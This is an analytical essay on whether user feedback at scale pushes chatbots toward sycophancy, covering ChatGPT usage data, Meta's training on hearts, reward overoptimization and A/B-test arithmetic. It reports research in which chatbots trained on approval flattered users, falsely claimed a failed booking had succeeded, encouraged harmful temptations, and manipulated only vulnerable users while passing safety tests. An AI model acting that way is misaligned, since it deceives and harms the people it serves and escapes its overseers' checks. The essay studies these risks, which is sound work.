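Some of the gaps are where Narayanan and Kapoor would expect them. Medical secretaries use AI far less than researchers had predicted from the content of their work (16.8 percent against 61 percent), and people also use it far less than predicted for tasks such as prescribing treatments. The economists point to privacy rules and the consequences of errors. They also found that people who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users with similar tasks do, which fits the idea that adoption takes practice. But people whose jobs suit AI are also more likely to use it at home, so habits seem to carry over between work and home.

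The clearest example of deployment without diffusion is ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025 to carry out whole tasks on a computer, such as building a financial model or buying the ingredients for a dinner party. OpenAI wanted 10 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users to use it. At its peak, around the launch, four million paying subscribers used it each week, according to an insider quoted by The Information. That was about 11 percent of the 35 million who paid, but only 0.6 percent of the 680 million who used ChatGPT. A few months later the number had dropped below one million.

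The insider said this was because people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose agent. OpenAI halved its forecast of what it would earn from agents in 2025. It is now trying again with agents called dots, which act without waiting for a request. Mediasat reported that OpenAI extended them to subscribers on its $20-a-month plan in December 2026. It is too early to know whether people will keep using them.

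Slow learning does seem to hold back the economic uses of AI, and it can do so even among people who already pay for the product and have access to the new feature. These uses are mostly work, or errands that resemble work. But anyone who can send a text message already knows how to have a conversation with a chatbot.

### How often people return and what they ask about

People also appear to be using ChatGPT more heavily. Those on its consumer plans sent 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2,627 million a day in June 2025, according to Chatterji and colleagues. Growth in the number of users accounts for most of this increase, but messages rose more than fivefold between July 2024 and July 2025 while weekly users rose about three and a half times, so the average user was sending at least 40 percent more. By the end of July 2025, 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages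 a week, or about 26 each, which is between three and four a day.

The researchers also grouped users by when they had signed up. People who joined earlier send more messages, and in every group the number of messages per active user has grown over time. The researchers think this is partly because the models have improved and partly because people slowly find new uses for what the models could already do. Some of the growth could also come from light users quitting, which raises the average among those who remain. But that can't explain all of it, because the total number of messages from the earliest users has also reached a new high, and losing members can't raise a group's total.

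OpenAI reports a similar pattern among more recent users. *Building abundant intelligence* says that six months after signing up, people send roughly 50 percent more messages a day and use ChatGPT for about twice as many kinds of work. It doesn't say whether the comparison includes people who had stopped using ChatGPT by then. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has said that users of the free version average seven interactions a day, according to a podcast summary, Shortform's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar on IPO* (2026). Subscribers to the $20 plan average three times as many, and those on the most expensive plan eleven times as many. These figures show how unevenly people use the product, but they don't prove that use has doubled since 2025, because an "interaction" may not be the same as a message.

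There is little independent data on how much time people spend using AI assistants. According to Epoch AI, ChatGPT users spent about 17 minutes a day in the app in November 2025, 6 percent more than in March, while Gemini users spent about 11 minutes, more than double the March figure. Visits to ChatGPT's website had been flat since September, perhaps because people were moving to the app. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) claimed that people spent four times as long with ChatGPT as with the next largest AI app, and four times as long as with all other AI apps combined. Both claims can be literally true only if people spend no time on AI apps outside the top two. OpenAI did not give the time in minutes.

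Paying is another sign of commitment, and the share of ChatGPT users who pay has risen after an earlier fall. ChatGPT had 6 million paying users out of 110 million in January 2024 and 20 million out of 500 million in April 2025, so the paying share fell from over 5 percent to 4 percent, as Epoch AI pointed out. By December 2026 more than 100 million people were paying, or about 8 percent of users. That total includes seats that businesses buy for their staff, so some of these users did not choose to pay. OpenAI has not separated those seats from personal subscriptions in the new total, as Sostav notes. In February 2026 the company separately counted more than 50 million personal subscribers and more than 9 million business users, so most paying users at that time had personal subscriptions.

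The biggest change is in what people use ChatGPT for. Chatterji and colleagues had a language model judge whether each message in a random sample of about 1.1 million conversations was likely to be part of someone's job, without any person reading them. Messages unrelated to work made up 53 percent of the total in June 2024 and 73 percent a year later. They rose eightfold, from 238 million to 1,911 million a day, while work messages rose a little more than threefold. The earliest users shifted towards personal use almost exactly as much as everyone else, so new users with different interests were not the main reason for the change.

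In a survey of American adults, 54.8 percent used generative AI outside work in the second quarter of 2026, up from 45.9 percent a year before, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*.

At home, people seem to have used ChatGPT largely for chores and homework rather than for anything intimate, at least on their computers and until 2024. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2025), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, studied the browsing records of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. They couldn't see what people typed into ChatGPT, so they looked at the websites people visited just before and after using it. These were more often sites for studying, looking for a job or finding information than sites for games or social media.

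In the OpenAI data, about 29 percent of messages are for practical guidance, which includes tutoring and how-to advice, about 24 percent are for finding information, and about 24 percent are for writing. Only 1.9 percent concern relationships and personal reflection. Marc Zao-Sanders had earlier estimated that therapy and companionship were the top use of generative AI, but he relied on posts from Reddit, Quora and similar sites, and Chatterji and colleagues reasonably doubt that such posts are representative.

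Their own sample has gaps too, since it excludes anyone who gave an age under 18, people who opted out of having their messages used for training, and deleted conversations. People may well be more likely to delete personal conversations than others, so the true share of personal conversations could be higher, but it is unlikely to be high enough that most people are using ChatGPT as a confidant.

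If 1.9 percent of messages in June 2025 concerned relationships and personal reflection, people were still sending about 50 million such messages a day.

### The use that matters for a feedback loop

The share of working hours in which people use AI is a poor measure of whether users' reactions could shape a chatbot. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot every night whether she was right in that day's quarrel with her sister. This adds nothing to any estimate of assisted working hours, but the company can record her daily visits and any thumbs-up she may give when the chatbot takes her side. A consultant who uses it for an hour each month to tidy up a report contributes more to the economy but gives the company far less data on what users like.

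The kind of question people ask matters, as well as how often they ask. Someone who asks for the qualifying time for the Boston Marathon wants a fact, and flattery can't improve the answer. If she asks for a training plan that suits her fitness, the chatbot could overrate her, and she may enjoy that. Chatterji and colleagues use almost the same two examples to distinguish seeking information from seeking practical guidance. The 1.9 percent of messages about relationships therefore understates the room for sycophancy. The 29 percent that ask for practical guidance probably overstates it, since they include a lot of requests for help with algebra homework.

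The same researchers sorted messages by what the user wanted. About 49 percent were "asking", meaning the user sought information or advice to understand something or make a better decision, and 40 percent were requests to produce something, such as an email. Asking was growing faster, and users rated the answers more highly. Those answers may really be better, but they are also the hardest for users to check, because users can judge an email by reading it but find out only later whether advice was good.

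"Deployment is not diffusion" also applies less to changes in how a chatbot talks than to new capabilities. People had to discover what ChatGPT Agent was for, and most never did. But if a company releases a slightly more flattering version of its chatbot, users get it the next day without choosing it or learning anything, and quite possibly without noticing. The automatic switch in GPT-5 likewise changed overnight which model answered people's questions. The slow part of diffusion for such changes is forming the habit of using a chatbot, and hundreds of millions of people already have that habit.

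Nobody outside the companies can say with much confidence how strong the habit is. An average of three or four messages a day could come from many people who each ask a few questions, or from a minority who talk to a chatbot for hours while the rest hardly use it. Researchers at Epoch AI say they don't know how much of ChatGPT's total output goes to such "power users". These figures also don't measure how often people act on a chatbot's advice without asking anyone else.

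## How user feedback changes a chatbot

When someone presses a heart under a chatbot's answer, the company records the reaction, but the model doesn't change at that moment. The company can later use the reaction to train a new model, choose between versions it has already built, or set goals for its engineers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a team at Meta about the company's Meta AI assistant, describes several of these uses.

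### Five routes from users to the model

Users change a chatbot most directly by rating its answers. Meta AI users can hold a finger on an answer and choose a heart, which they do for about one answer in a thousand. Han and colleagues used these hearts because paid raters may have different preferences from ordinary users. They trained a reward model on a million answers, 100,000 of which had received a heart, to estimate how likely an answer was to get one. They then used its scores to train a version of Llama, Meta's language model.

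Past user reactions can help decide which version of a chatbot people get. Meta's team looked back at ten versions of its chatbot, none of them directly trained to win hearts. It compared each version's average score from the reward model, which is trained on past reactions, with the change in hearts when real users tried that version in an A/B test. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would be perfect. The team therefore suggests using the score, together with separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, to block a version before release if it is likely to earn fewer hearts.

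A company can also aim for retention or time spent. Meta chose hearts over the thumbs-up button partly because they were more closely related to retention. Among new users, a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of answers given hearts on the first day was associated with 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5 percent for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, since enthusiastic people may both press hearts and come back. The team didn't train on retention itself, which it considers much harder to model, but lists it among the signals to explore later. OpenAI has boasted of how long people spend with ChatGPT, but that is not evidence that it trains its models to prolong conversations.

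Memory and personalization can change what a user sees without any new training. ChatGPT's memory, for example, carries information about a person from one conversation to the next. If earlier training has taught the model to please, it can use this information to cater to that person's tastes. Williams, Carroll and colleagues warn in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that users might even unintentionally train a model to behave harmfully only towards people with their own profile.

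Companies can also train on conversations that nobody has rated. Meta's team took some of the requests for its training runs from real use. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users opt out of having it train on their messages, which implies that it may train on everyone else's but doesn't show how. Training a chatbot to imitate long, happy conversations could make it more sycophantic, while using only people's questions and scoring new answers for accuracy might make it less so.

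### The training objective

Engineers usually express what they want from training as a single quantity to maximize. If a company scores answers for both quality and user approval, a simple version is:

maximize E[ q(x, y) + w · a(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

- x is the user's request and y is the chatbot's answer.
- π is the chatbot in training, which gives each possible answer some probability. π_ref is the reference model, usually the chatbot as it was before this round of training.
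- q is the answer's score for quality, and a is its predicted approval from users. The weight w sets how much approval counts.
- E means the average over many requests and over the answers that the chatbot in training gives to them.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the chatbot's answers have moved from those of the reference model. To calculate it, one takes the answers the new chatbot gives and averages the logarithm of how many times more likely each has become. It is zero if nothing has changed. If the new chatbot always gives one particular answer that the reference model gave one time in ten, it is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3.
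- β is the price of moving away from the reference model. A high β keeps the chatbot close to its old behaviour.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the exact solution for an idealized chatbot. In the notation used here, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's total score, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

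Suppose a man shows a chatbot his first novel and asks whether to send it to publishers. The reference model gives him a candid answer 80 percent of the time and a flattering one 20 percent. The candid answer scores 1 for quality and 0 for approval, and the flattering one scores 0.5 for quality and 1 for approval. The table shows how often he would get flattery after training.

| Weight on approval (w) | Flattery when β = 0.5 | Flattery when β = 0.25 |
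|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 65% |

These invented numbers illustrate how the weight w determines whether training favours candour or flattery, while a lower β strengthens whichever it favours. Training hard on a score that rewards candour therefore makes the chatbot more candid. The number of users doesn't appear in the formula, though it may influence the values of w and β that a company chooses.

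Meta trained for each goal on a separate set of requests instead of adding up the scores for every answer. It gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and built three versions of the chatbot with different weights for hearts: 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive version.

### Over-optimization

A reward model only estimates what people want, so a company can rely on it too much. Over-optimization means optimizing a chatbot for an imperfect measure so much that it gets worse at what the measure is supposed to capture. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the standard account. The three OpenAI researchers couldn't afford to have people judge answers at every stage, so they used a large reward model's scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models to imitate the large one, using up to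 90,000 comparisons. They then optimized a chatbot for the smaller models' scores and measured how the true reward changed.

One of their methods was best-of-n selection, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. The more answers there are to choose from, the more the selected ones differ from the chatbot's usual answers. The KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which for large n is about ln n − 1. Gao and colleagues found that the true reward followed a simple curve:

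R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, α describes how quickly the answers improve at first, and β describes how quickly the improvement reverses. Both are constants fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the penalty in the training objective. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve gives these values:

| Distance from the original chatbot (d) | Answers to choose from (n) | True reward (R) |
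|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

The true reward peaks at d = 2. At d = 4 it is back to zero, so the answers are no better than the original chatbot's, although the small reward model scores them far higher. Gao and colleagues worked out the curve from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning they found a slightly different formula, d(α − β log d), but the true reward again rose and then fell.

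If the reward model's score were true quality plus bell-shaped noise, and both varied equally, picking higher-scoring answers would improve true quality by only half as much as the score, but it would never make the answers worse on average. For the true reward to fall, the errors must follow some other pattern. For example, the reward model might overrate a type of answer that was rare in its training data.

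The KL penalty is meant to prevent this, but in these experiments it had much the same effect as stopping the training early. It limited how far the chatbot moved from its starting point but did not raise the true reward at any given distance. The researchers caution that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also found over-optimization in methods that train a chatbot directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues had no clear formula for the effect of more preference data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the logarithm of the number of comparisons and the KL divergence the company allows.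 If data is the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm and so raises the gain by only about 40 percent. The formula fitted their results for between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and fitted nearly as well when random noise had reversed a third of the labels.

Aouad and colleagues also used a large reward model in place of people, and they list human preferences as something still to test. In both experiments, the large model's scores therefore count as the true reward. More data helps a small reward model imitate those scores more closely, but it would not correct them if they favored flattery.

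Meta's experiment randomly assigned real users to the three versions of its chatbot, and each version answered at least a million requests. The moderate version received 9.7 percent more hearts than the baseline, and the aggressive version received 28 percent more. Hearts are rare, so even the larger increase only raised them from 0.1 to 0.128 percent of answers. The smaller increase is less certain than it looks, because it only just passed the usual test of statistical significance, and the test treated every request as independent even though one person may have sent many.

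Both versions became more cheerful and said goodbye more often. People tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The share of answers containing the word rose from 0.72 percent in the baseline to 2 percent in the moderate version and 2.8 percent in the aggressive one. In one conversation, the aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye to someone who was typing gibberish.

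Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A chatbot trained to keep people talking would probably ask more, so training for approval and training for time spent can have opposite effects. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

### Why people reward agreement

The goodbyes were specific to one button, but sycophancy arises more generally from what people prefer. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues analyzed comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training assistants, to see what predicted people's choice of answer. Agreement with the user's views was among the strongest predictors, according to a summary in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026). Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Sharma and colleagues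 also found sycophancy in all five leading assistants they tested, as *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity in Adaptive AI Systems* (2026) reports. That paper suggests sycophancy may arise because a single score mixes displeasure at a wrong answer with displeasure at an uncomfortable one.

Chatbots could pick up flattery from the text they first learn from, so a preference for agreement in the data doesn't prove that training on it makes them more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues work out when it does. If training is gentle, agreement with false beliefs becomes more common when the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average score than correcting ones. If training is strong, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can be enough to cause the increase. Training has little agreement to amplify if the chatbot almost never agrees with a particular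 mistake to begin with.

Researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, a chatbot wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and publicly available reward models scored them. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Because every question contained a false belief, this figure does not measure how often training rewards flattery in ordinary conversations.

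They then used best-of-n selection to increase the optimization pressure. As n grew, the chatbot became more sycophantic where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less sycophantic where it scored correction higher. Across all the questions, the chatbot was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* also describes a study of 17 models in which training on preferences increased sycophancy, while greater size and training for reasoning made models more resistant. The finding about size conflicts with the older studies that Shapira and colleagues cite, in which larger models were more sycophantic.

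Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that chatbots become more sycophantic when users rate answers to their own requests, as with a thumbs-up button, than when paid raters do the rating. Someone who believes a myth and asks a chatbot about it will tend to mistake agreement for accuracy, whereas a rater who doesn't share the belief can recognize the error.

People seem to prefer flattering advice about their own quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives over eight rounds with a chatbot, randomly assigned to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified. Those who got the flattering version rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality and said they were 13 percent more likely to use it again for similar questions. They were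 also 25 percent more convinced that they had been in the right and 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In a companion experiment, 804 people read an imaginary dispute and an AI's verdict on it. The effects on quality ratings and willingness to use the AI again were the same size, and the effects on judgment were larger.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published an expanded version in *Science* under the same title, reporting three experiments with 2,405 participants in all. They also tested 11 leading models and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did.

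The comparison in the live experiment was rather extreme, because the researchers had told the other chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants may have disliked being condemned more than they liked being flattered, and some may have been in the right. The experiment didn't test whether people would prefer flattery to a kind answer that also explained the other person's side. The researchers also asked participants whether they would come back, but didn't observe whether they did. Even so, participants called the flattering chatbot fair and objective about as often as the other one, so many of them probably didn't realize it was flattering them.

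### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams and colleagues tested whether training a chatbot on user feedback could produce worse behavior than flattery. They started with a small, safety-trained version of Llama and simulated the users with another language model. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot on which ones the simulated users had liked and disliked.

In one of the four settings, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to respond badly to news of the error, and they couldn't see what the tool had done. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway. In another setting, users talked about temptations such as drugs or theft, and the chatbot learned to encourage them because they rewarded it for doing so.

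Not everyone would realistically reward such encouragement, so the researchers repeated the second experiment with only 2 percent of users rewarding it. The descriptions of those users suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The other 98 percent seemed independent and rewarded sound advice. The chatbot learned to tell the two groups apart, encouraging the vulnerable users and behaving properly with everyone else. This happened even without explicit descriptions of gullibility.

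A company could easily miss such behaviour. After training with 2 percent vulnerable users, the chatbot scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. An A/B test of average satisfaction wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the vulnerable users were satisfied.

Ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as three quarters of the training data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the tests. The researchers also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about its success and instead became more inclined to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

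These experiments show that the training method can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often this happens in real products. The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, and they consider the feedback realistic for at least some small groups of people. In the main experiments they also trained on user feedback alone, whereas even Meta's aggressive version gave helpfulness more than twice the weight of hearts. They didn't test real users because it would have been expensive and possibly unethical. However, they cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human judgments led models to mislead the people judging their answers to factual and coding questions.

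### When approval tracks quality

One objection is that people mostly approve of good answers, so a chatbot trained on approval should mostly give good answers. Several of these results support it. Meta's team found that hearts and helpfulness generally went together. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, every question contained a mistake, but for most questions the reward models scored correcting it above agreeing with it, and stronger optimization then made the chatbot more truthful. The true reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments also rose before it fell, so moderate optimization helped.

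Approval is a good guide when users can check an answer and bear the consequences of mistakes themselves, as programmers do when they run the chatbot's code. It is a poorer guide when users can't check. Meta's reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, presumably because many of the people who sent hearts couldn't distinguish them either. It also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, since few people send a heart after a refusal.

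Users can also approve of an answer that harms them later. A traveller might give a thumbs-up for a ticket before learning that it doesn't exist. Sometimes the answer harms somebody else, who can't rate it. For example, a chatbot might persuade a man that he owes his brother no apology.

Approval and quality may stop matching during training, even if they matched well before it. Hearts and helpfulness generally went together at Meta, but the average helpfulness score fell by 4 percent in the moderate version and 16 percent in the aggressive one. The paper's introduction nevertheless says the 28 percent gain in hearts came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". The team's explanation is that training for hearts left less room to train for helpfulness, which may explain some of the loss. That part of the loss would not be a sign that users had rewarded bad answers.

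### Possible fixes

The simplest remedy is to give approval less weight. Meta's team preferred the moderate version, which gained hearts, lost a little helpfulness, and didn't say goodbye over and over. For future work, the team suggests rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer scores well for helpfulness, so that a goodbye in the middle of a conversation would get no reward.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They prove that, for their idealized chatbot, a penalty of the right size stops training from increasing agreement while changing the chatbot's other behaviour as little as possible. They haven't tested their version, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n selection. Agreement is hard to detect reliably because a chatbot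 can endorse a belief by choosing which facts to mention, and training against an imperfect detector may teach it to flatter in ways the detector misses. The method also requires knowing that the belief is false, which is seldom possible for personal questions such as whether to leave a husband.

Users can reduce sycophancy themselves by changing how they phrase their messages. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, researchers have found that chatbots are more sycophantic when people state a view than when they ask a question, and more so when people sound certain. Rephrasing the statement as a question reduced sycophancy more than explicitly telling the chatbot not to be sycophantic did. This can help people who suspect a chatbot is flattering them, but many participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiment thought the flattering chatbot was objective.

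## Whether optimization pressure grows with the number of users

The third step of the challenge is the claim that pressure from user feedback grows with the number of users. That number doesn't appear in the formula for training a chatbot, so it can matter only indirectly. A larger audience gives a company more ratings to train on, allows bigger A/B tests, and makes pleasing people more profitable. Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much each adds.

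### Two imaginary companies

A company with a billion weekly users could train its chatbot on the judgments of paid raters and on questions with known answers, and never use its users' ratings in training or in deciding which version to release. Another company, with a million weekly users on a companion app (a chatbot that plays a friend or partner), could train on every heart and thumbs-up it can collect and give approval a high weight.

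Suppose that every user of either chatbot asks once a week who was right in a quarrel. Suppose also that the large company's chatbot flatters the user 1 percent of the time, since paid raters can like agreement too, and that the companion does so 40 percent of the time. A companion user is forty times as likely to be flattered, because optimization pressure is much stronger there. But the large company's chatbot still gives 10 million flattering answers a week, against the companion's 400,000, because its exposure is a thousand times greater.

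Commercial incentive is also different from optimization pressure. In this story, the large company would earn far more than the app if one more user in a thousand came back each week, but it does nothing to bring that about. The challenge holds only if optimization pressure, and not only exposure, rises with the audience.

### How many ratings a company needs

In July 2025, ChatGPT's users were sending 18 billion messages a week. If they reacted to one answer in a thousand, the rate at which Meta AI's users give hearts, they would produce about 18 million reactions a week, or more than 100,000 an hour. Meta trained its reward model on 100,000 hearts, and Gao and colleagues trained their small reward models on at most 90,000 comparisons, so ChatGPT would collect as many reactions in an hour as either team used.

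The companion app could collect them too. If its million users each send 26 messages a week, the ChatGPT average, they produce 26,000 reactions a week and reach 100,000 in about a month. People who treat a chatbot as a friend probably send more messages than that, so it may take less than a month. But a heart contains less information than a comparison, because it shows that someone liked an answer but not which of two answers they would have preferred. Even if the app needed ten times as many reactions, it could collect them in under a year.

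Further data adds little once a company has this much. In Aouad and colleagues' formula, the best achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 100 million users to 1.2 billion would multiply the weekly reactions by twelve but raise the possible gain by only about 8 percent. That figure is a rough guide, because it applies the formula well beyond the range Aouad and colleagues tested. If the gain is instead limited by how far the company lets the chatbot move from its starting point, the extra data adds nothing.

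ChatGPT probably had enough data years ago on tastes that most people share, such as a liking for agreement. In November 2023 it had 100 million weekly users. Even if each sent half as many messages as people did in 2025, they would have produced 100,000 reactions within a day. Data could still be scarce for a language that few users speak, or for the tastes of a small group.

The formula also leaves out the value of having recent ratings. Ratings of an old version's answers are a poor guide to a new version that writes differently. A company as large as OpenAI can replace them within hours of a release, while the companion app would need weeks.

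### What larger tests can detect

A company that compares two versions of a chatbot has to distinguish a real difference from chance. Statisticians usually accept a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and want an 80 percent chance of noticing a real one. With those standards, the smallest change that a company can reliably detect is about

δ = 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of people who do something under the current version, such as returning the next week, and n is the number of people who get each version. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the 5 percent standard, and 0.84, which comes from the 80 percent standard. If half of all users return, the formula gives these values:

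| Users who get each version | Smallest detectable change in the share who return |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 percentage points |
| 1 million | 0.2 points |
| 100 million | 0.02 points |

The smallest detectable change shrinks with the square root of the number of users, so a company with twelve times as many users can detect changes only about 3.5 times smaller. Detecting a change of 0.1 points requires nearly 4 million people on each version. The companion app has too few users for that test, and even with half of them on each version, it could detect nothing smaller than about 0.28 points.

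Fifty successive changes that each bring back 0.02 percent more users would together raise retention by a point, but a company can't deliberately choose changes whose effects it can't detect. *Family learning* (2017), a statistics paper motivated by testing at internet companies, calls it a misconception that such companies always have ample data for their tests. A few very active users can make averages unreliable, and companies want to look at subgroups and involve as few people as possible in each experiment. More users would therefore still be useful to a company that already has many.

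Meta's test of hearts shows that even a large experiment can be too small to reliably detect a modest effect. Each version had a million requests, but hearts were so rare that the smallest increase Meta could reliably detect was about 12.5 percent. The moderate version's increase of 9.7 percent was below that, and a repeat of the test would detect a real increase of that size only a little more than half the time. According to Han and colleagues, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to almost 19 percent.

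To detect a 1 percent increase in hearts, a company would need about 157 million answers from each version. At its June 2025 message volume, ChatGPT could collect them in about three hours, while the companion app would need twelve weeks. An increase of 28 percent, as in Meta's aggressive version, takes about 230,000 answers per version, which the app could collect in three hours. All of these times are underestimates because hearts from the same person aren't independent, but the comparison between the two companies still holds. Both can detect a large increase quickly, but only the larger company can do the same for a very small one.

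An early chatbot study found a large difference with even fewer people. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017) tested several ways of choosing a chatbot's replies on users of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. A little over a thousand ratings were enough to show that one method scored significantly higher than all the others, at 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Companies with more users can run finer tests, but *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) points out that small samples are enough if most of the gains come from rare, large successes. A later version of the paper, quoted in the blog post *The inequality of A/B testing*, found this pattern at Microsoft's search engine Bing, where the best 2 percent of ideas produced 74.8 percent of the gains. An additional unit of test data was worth about a tenth as much as the average unit Bing already had. If chatbots are similar,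 a company with a million users can find most of the changes that strongly affect approval.

Large companies can also test more ideas because they have more users. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) explains that when large successes are common enough, a company should divide its users equally among many small tests. According to slides by Dmitriev (2016), Bing ran roughly 300 to 500 experiments at a time and showed each variant to between 100,000 and several million people, sometimes tens of millions. A company with a billion users could run even more, but only if its staff could think of that many changes worth trying. Past some point, the optimization pressure from running more tests depends on the number of engineers rather than users.

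Test results can also become training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Statistical Feedback* (2023) describes how this could work for a character in a text-based game. The company gives two versions of the character to similar groups of players and compares a business measure such as retention. It then labels the better-performing version's replies as preferred and trains a model on those labels, much as it would on human ratings. This lets a company train on whether people come back, even if nobody rates a reply. The paper is a proposal and doesn't show that any large chatbot company trains this way.

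### When a small group becomes large enough to learn from

In Williams and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot learned to treat a vulnerable 2 percent of simulated users differently from the rest. Vulnerable groups may make up a much smaller share of real users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the shares of weekly users who show possible signs of a mental health emergency or of an unusually strong attachment to the chatbot. The table applies those shares to audiences of different sizes, including the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had when OpenAI published the estimates.

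| Possible signs in a given week | Share of users | Of 1 million | Of 100 million | Of 800 million | Of 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 700 | 70,000 | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,500 | 150,000 | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,500 | 150,000 | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The rows can't be added, because some people show more than one kind of sign. They aren't counts of people whom ChatGPT has harmed, since many would have been ill or suicidal anyway. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially, and that when a condition is very rare, even an accurate detector can flag more healthy people than sick ones. The figures for 1.2 billion users assume the shares have stayed the same since October 2025.

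These groups provide far fewer ratings than their size suggests. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.01 percent of messages. With 1.2 billion users each sending 26 messages a week, that is about 3 million messages a week. If users rate one answer in a thousand, those messages produce about 3,000 ratings. At the same rates, an app with a million users would get two or three ratings a week and need most of a year to collect a hundred. The number of users therefore matters much more here than for tastes that everyone shares.

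Nobody has established how many such reactions a chatbot needs before it learns to treat a group differently. Williams and colleagues varied the vulnerable group's share of users, not the size of the company. Their 2 percent is nearly thirty times OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania, and the share stays the same as a company grows. Meta's training run used about 1.28 million examples (10,000 steps of 128 each). If Meta had drawn all of them at random from conversations like ChatGPT's, about 128 would have shown signs of psychosis or mania, whether the chatbot had a million users or a billion. A company would have to train for longer or deliberately select those conversations to give the group more influence.

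A chatbot might also not need examples from the group itself. If it learns from millions of lonely people that they like to hear they are special, it may say the same to someone who believes he is receiving secret messages. And a small product can attract a high concentration of vulnerable users. If 5 percent of the companion app's users were unusually attached to it, that would be only 50,000 people, but their share would be well above the 2 percent that was enough in the simulation.

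A large audience also makes it easier to protect small groups of users. OpenAI used real conversations to identify risks and worked with clinicians to write detailed guides to good and bad answers. It estimates that, after further training, a new version of GPT-5 gave 65 percent fewer answers that broke the company's guidelines in difficult mental health conversations than the version released in August. OpenAI measured this itself, against its own rules, but a small company would be unlikely to have had enough conversations to measure it at all.

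The formula for A/B tests leads to the same conclusion. Among a million users, only about 700 would show signs of psychosis or mania, and a company could detect only changes of about 7.5 points or more in their behavior. Among 100 million users, it could detect changes as small as about 0.75 points. The larger sample helps only if the company can identify these people and measures something other than their satisfaction.

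### What a returning user is worth

If a new version raises retention by 0.1 percentage points, one more user in a thousand comes back. That is 100,000 people for a company with 100 million users and 1.2 million for one with 1.2 billion. This gain grows in direct proportion to the number of users, unlike the gains from more data or larger tests.

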